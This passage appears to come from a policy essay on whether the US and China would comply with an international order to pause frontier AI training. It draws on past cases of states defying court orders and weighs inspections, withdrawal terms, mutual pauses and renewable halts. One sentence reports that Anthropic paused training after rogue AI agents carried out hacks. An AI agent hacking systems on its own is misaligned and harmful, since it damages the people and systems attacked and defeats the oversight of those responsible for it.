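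That answer depends on a belief that neither government has acted on. Xi talks about human control, but China has not announced any limit on its own developers' training, and Trump resisted curbs even with Xi at the White House, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Evidence from the next few years could change their minds, but until it does, the case for expecting defiance is stronger.

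### Why it might obey in part

In the record, states more often obey late or incompletely than defy an order from start to finish. Russia's obedience over the Arctic Sunrise and Poland's over Białowieża were late or incomplete in this way. Governments seem to look for a way to end the dispute once they have most of what they wanted.

AI companies might give a government a way to comply with an order to pause without accepting the court's authority. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). At the start of September Anthropic paused some of its own training after rogue AI agents had carried out hacks (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). An American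 president under an order to pause could announce that the country's developers had chosen to slow down for safety reasons, while insisting that no foreign judge had any say in it. Unlike France, the US government would not have to stop any activity of its own.

The value of a late pause depends on where the danger lies. If it lies in the model now being trained, a pause that starts a month late achieves very little, because the developer already has the finished model and can copy it. By contrast, when a tuna fleet stops late, the fish it has not caught are still in the sea. If the danger grows from one generation of models to the next, a late pause is still valuable because it delays the next generation. The ban on new drilling off Ghana similarly restricted future activity.

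A voluntary pause would also be poor evidence that the order had worked, because companies stop training when their own test results worry them and start again when they think they have fixed the problem, which may be well before the court or technical body agrees.

### Terms that could improve the odds

The record supports inspection more strongly than any other measure. Satellite pictures exposed both Nicaragua's channels and Poland's felling at Białowieża, while Japan's tuna figures, which outsiders could not check, later turned out to be doubtful. Inspection does nothing to stop open defiance like Venezuela's, but an AI pause is most vulnerable to secret cheating.

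Scher and colleagues would gather all but the smallest groups of AI chips into declared sites with inspectors, cameras and power meters. They also suggest keeping the connections between chips slow. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so slowly connected chips can serve customers but are of little use for large-scale training. For suspected hidden sites they propose challenge inspections, with access within 24 hours and no more than twenty a year in any one country. The weak point is again that the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and the suspected state may be a member. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, and the suspected state has no vote.

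Advance consent to a court's jurisdiction has a more mixed record. China and Russia denied jurisdiction under UNCLOS despite having consented to it, and the United States left treaties that let other states sue it. States have behaved better when they chose the court and the question together, as Canada and the United States did over the Gulf of Maine. A treaty covering only training limits would come closer to that, since a government could hardly claim that an order to pause training was really about something else.

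A government can still withdraw, but the drafts set very different terms. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must send its AI chips abroad to a place the Council approves or make them permanently inoperable. They admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work in practice, and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and accepted the sanctions that followed. Finke sets the notice period at four months, out of concern that a country outside the treaty might suddenly buy enough chips to catch up. The fastest anyone has built a leading data centre is about four months, so members would need no more warning than that to stay ahead. About seven in ten of the 86 treaties that other scholars had compared had longer notice periods. A short notice period makes it easier for a government to sign, but it also lets a government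 that dislikes an order leave the treaty before the next one.

Requiring both the United States and China to pause would address the biggest drawback of pausing, which is losing ground to a rival. If the United States were seven months ahead and paused alone for 90 days, it would lose about three months of its lead. If China paused for the same 90 days, the lead would stay the same. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a worldwide slowdown but warned that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai also interprets the proposal as a pause that depends on verification and requires both countries to take part.

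The earlier cases give this only modest support. Japan cut its catch under an order that also limited its rivals, but Iceland ignored one that also limited Britain, because it wanted the British boats gone. Mutual limits help when a government mostly fears falling behind, which fairly describes the AI race. They may work better for AI than they did for fish, although no case in the record involved two rivals of this kind. Their effect would also fade as other countries caught up, and Scher and colleagues expect the next one after China to do so within a couple of years unless the treaty includes it.

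Short, renewable halts have the least direct support, since none of the orders graded earlier was set to expire after a few months. The indirect evidence is better, because Ghana and India obeyed orders that delayed their projects without ending them. A government could agree to a 90-day pause without accepting that anyone may stop its AI programme for good, and could describe each renewal as a new decision of its own. Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to lapse will spend the time preparing to train harder afterwards. A series of halts could then end in a larger burst of training than the one it had prevented, unless inspectors also counted the chips developers bought during the halts.
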